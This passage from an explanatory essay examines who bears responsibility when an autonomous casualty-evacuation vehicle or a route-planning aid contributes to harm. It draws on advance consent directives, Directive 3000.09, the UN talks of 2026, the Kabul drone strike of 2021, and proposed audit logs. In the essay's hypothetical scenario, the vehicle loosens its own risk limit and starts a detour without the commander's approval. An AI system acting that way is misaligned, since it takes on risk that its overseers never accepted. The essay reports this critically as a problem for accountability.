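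The commander in the evacuation story could end up in a similar position. Suppose the UGV's slower speed gives a drone time to find it. The log shows that the commander agreed to the slower speed, though the message contained no figures and arrived in the middle of a battle. *Automation bias* makes agreement even more likely. Devitt considers people in this position not responsible, because the system around them has taken away their awareness and ability to act.

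Devitt also points out that people may avoid intervening to escape blame. A commander who never answers the UGV's messages leaves no approvals in the log. Investigators who treat each reply as an acceptance of risk would therefore discourage replies. A fairer console would have two buttons, "received" and "approved", and would offer the second only when the commander can still change what happens.

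### Consent given in advance

To address the problem of time, Devitt proposes that commanders accept the risks before the mission by signing the advance control directives described earlier.

The medical model can help judge whether a commander's signature shows informed acceptance of a risk. A patient's consent may be invalid if doctors gave misleading or incomplete information, and courts give more weight to wishes that follow sustained discussion with experts than to those expressed in a single conversation. By these standards, a spoken order given under fire is weak consent to anything complicated. A directive that took weeks to prepare is stronger, unless the officer signed it as a routine form. If staff left failures out of the test results they gave a commander, the commander would not have consented to the real risk, and the staff would have to answer for the omission.

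The comparison with patients has an important flaw, because a patient accepts a risk to their own body, while the commander accepts one to somebody else's. Devitt concedes that commanders don't put themselves in physical danger by signing, but replies that they still risk legal consequences and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused harm that they believe was wrong. Those risks may make commanders careful, but they don't give the casualty a say. An army could ask soldiers in advance how they would weigh their own survival against danger to the rest of the team, although many might answer differently once wounded.

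A directive may also outlast the person who signed it. If one officer signs in March and another uses the UGV in June, Devitt suggests that the higher commander should understand the directive for each machine under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. For that to be more than a formality, the new commander would need to read the directive and either sign it again or change it.

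### The people who set the estimates

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, would move human judgement further from the battlefield. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable safeguard in combat, because the operator has little time and often no better information than the system. He thinks people should decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and operators should then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

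Santoro's argument is about choosing targets, and it applies only partly to an evacuation. A commander who has just come under fire may well have information about the enemy that the UGV lacks. How much another soldier's life should count against the casualty's also depends on the unit's situation that day. But Santoro is right that many decisions about risk are made before a commander chooses a route. For example, whoever sets the console to show averages without ranges influences every route that commanders choose with it.

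Santoro concludes that everyone in the chain shares accountability, in different degrees. An engineer, or an official who bought the system, is less accountable for an honest mistake made while following sound procedures than for ignoring a known fault. Military law already distinguishes mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing by soldiers, and he wants to extend these distinctions to designers, buyers and testers.

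People can share accountability for a risk without sharing in the decision to accept it. The testers can't accept the risk of this evacuation because they don't know about it, but they can answer for their claim that the software's estimates are reliable in woods, in dry weather and against small drones. If the estimate fails under those conditions because they skipped a test, the fault is largely theirs. If the commander used the UGV in deep snow after a clear warning, the fault is the commander's. If the unit's workshop replaced the radio and told nobody, an investigator should start with the workshop.

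### What the rules cover in late 2026

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Santoro notes, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve every attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the evacuation UGV or its route planner. It would apply to a machine gun mounted on the UGV if the gun selected its own targets.

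The update that the president ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September, but no revised text seems to have been published. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called in July for updated definitions because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees of changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Both provisions concern weapons, so Congress wouldn't learn anything about evacuation vehicles from them.

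The international talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, have the same limit. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That excludes vehicles that only carry people and software that recommends a route to a commander.

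The draft is still a useful guide to what governments think accountability requires. It says that responsibility can't be transferred to machines, and that states must ensure individuals are accountable through a chain of human command. It also calls for understandable interfaces, training in what the system can and can't do, measures against automation bias, and internal investigations of incidents that may have been unlawful.

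Under one of its measures, states should ensure that a system can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. The UGV in the wood relaxed its own limit from 5% to 7%, which looks doubtful by that standard, although diplomats could argue about whether the change is significant.

In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, urged governments to keep such details. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supports requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft did not include.

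The expert group agreed its final report on 4 September. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the member states had settled the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. But Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The final report may therefore not keep all the wording of the December draft.

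Governments then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Decisions needed consensus, and Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with a compromise under which the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

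Less well-known rules matter more for the evacuation UGV. The Army's risk-management manual applies to the mission whatever vehicle the commander sends. The military safety standard requires named officials to accept the equipment's risks, and the 2024 test manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems whether or not they carry weapons. None of these was written to settle who has accepted a risk that the vehicle takes by itself, such as starting the detour.

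| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Evacuation UGV | Planning aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version, update ordered | No, if unarmed | No, unless part of a weapon |
| UN draft elements | Not binding, talks until 2028 | No | No |
| Army risk-management manual | In force | Yes, for the mission | Yes, when a commander uses its estimates |
| Military safety standard | In force | Yes, for accidents | Yes, if its errors could cause accidents |
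| Manual on testing AI | In force, with exclusions | Yes | Yes, unless it uses an excluded method |

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

Rules about human judgement don't guarantee that anyone will be held responsible when that judgement is wrong. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city. American officers believed the car was carrying explosives for another attack on the airport. The missile killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other civilians, including seven children.

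People had several hours to make this judgement. They had intelligence that attackers would use a white Corolla, and they followed Ahmadi's car through the city. They interpreted ordinary events, such as men loading containers, as preparations for an attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, at first called the strike "righteous". On 10 September *The New York Times* published video evidence that the containers probably held water. A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, admitted the strike was a mistake and said he was fully responsible for it.

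Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, investigated and found errors, poor communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The drone's video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss. He found no violation of the law and left decisions about discipline to commanders. McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of US Special Operations Command, recommended no punishment, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin agreed in December.

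The Kabul case suggests that a chain of responsibility is not enough. The chain was intact, and no autonomous machine had obscured who did what. A general had publicly taken responsibility, and he then helped to decide that nobody should face a penalty. Sparrow could reply that there were at least people whom officials might fairly have punished but chose not to. That choice may even have been right, if each person acted reasonably on what they knew. But the victims' relatives had no way to test whether it was, because the same organisation held the evidence, judged it and decided on the consequences.

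A user of the UGV's console could make the same errors. If software had given the officers in Kabul a 90% probability that the car held a bomb, it could have reinforced their mistake. It could also have helped if it had displayed other explanations for a man loading containers into a car. An investigator would need a copy of what the officers saw to tell which had happened.

### Records and signatures

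The Army's standard risk worksheet has space for the name, rank and signature of the person who approves a mission. An autonomous vehicle needs additional records because people accept parts of the risk at different times, sometimes months before the mission. For the evacuation UGV, an investigator would want at least the following records.

| Record | Who signs it | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
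| Software version, test results and known limits | Official who approved the vehicle | Whether the estimates were meant for such a mission |
| Repairs and updates since testing | Head of the unit's workshop | Whether the vehicle was still the one tested |
| Rules for a lost link | Commander who authorised them | Whether the UGV was allowed to exceed a limit |
| Copy of the screen, with the rejected routes | Saved automatically | What the commander knew |
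| The order, its limits and a short reason | Commander, by voice | Who accepted which risk, and why |
| Times of every message and reply | Saved automatically | Whether an approval came before the risk or after it |

Only one of these requires the commander to do anything during the fight, which is to give a short reason for the choice. The commander could say, "Route two, to keep fire off the unit, accepting a slower trip", and the console would store it with the commander's identity and the time. If that takes five seconds, it lowers the casualty's chance of survival by at most about 0.05 percentage points. The reason is worth recording because figures alone wouldn't show how the commander had weighed the risk to the casualty against the risk to the other soldiers.

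The message times matter most for the detour. Suppose, with invented times, that the UGV reaches the tree at 14:25:00, sends its first message at 14:25:10 and starts the detour at 14:25:20. The network delivers the message at 14:30:10, and the commander opens it at 14:30:20 and approves the detour at 14:30:30. If the log stored only "detour approved", an investigator might conclude that the commander had authorised the whole detour. With the full log, the investigator can see that the UGV drove for more than five minutes without the commander's approval, and knows to look at the rules for a lost link and who signed them.

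The UGV can't transmit its log from a dead zone, so the only copy covering the minutes when nobody is supervising is on the vehicle. A drone strike that kills the casualty may also destroy the log. Aircraft carry crash-resistant recorders for this reason, and a UGV that carries people could have a small one. It could also send the stored log as soon as it regains contact, before it reaches the hospital.

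Someone outside the unit should also hold a copy of the log. After Kabul, journalists needed security-camera footage to challenge the official account, and few evacuation routes have security cameras. If the commander's headquarters keeps the only log, the people who may have to answer for a death also control the evidence. An inspector general's office could receive the log automatically whenever a casualty dies on board or the UGV exceeds a limit without permission. The second condition would cover the detour in the story, even though the soldier reached surgery alive.
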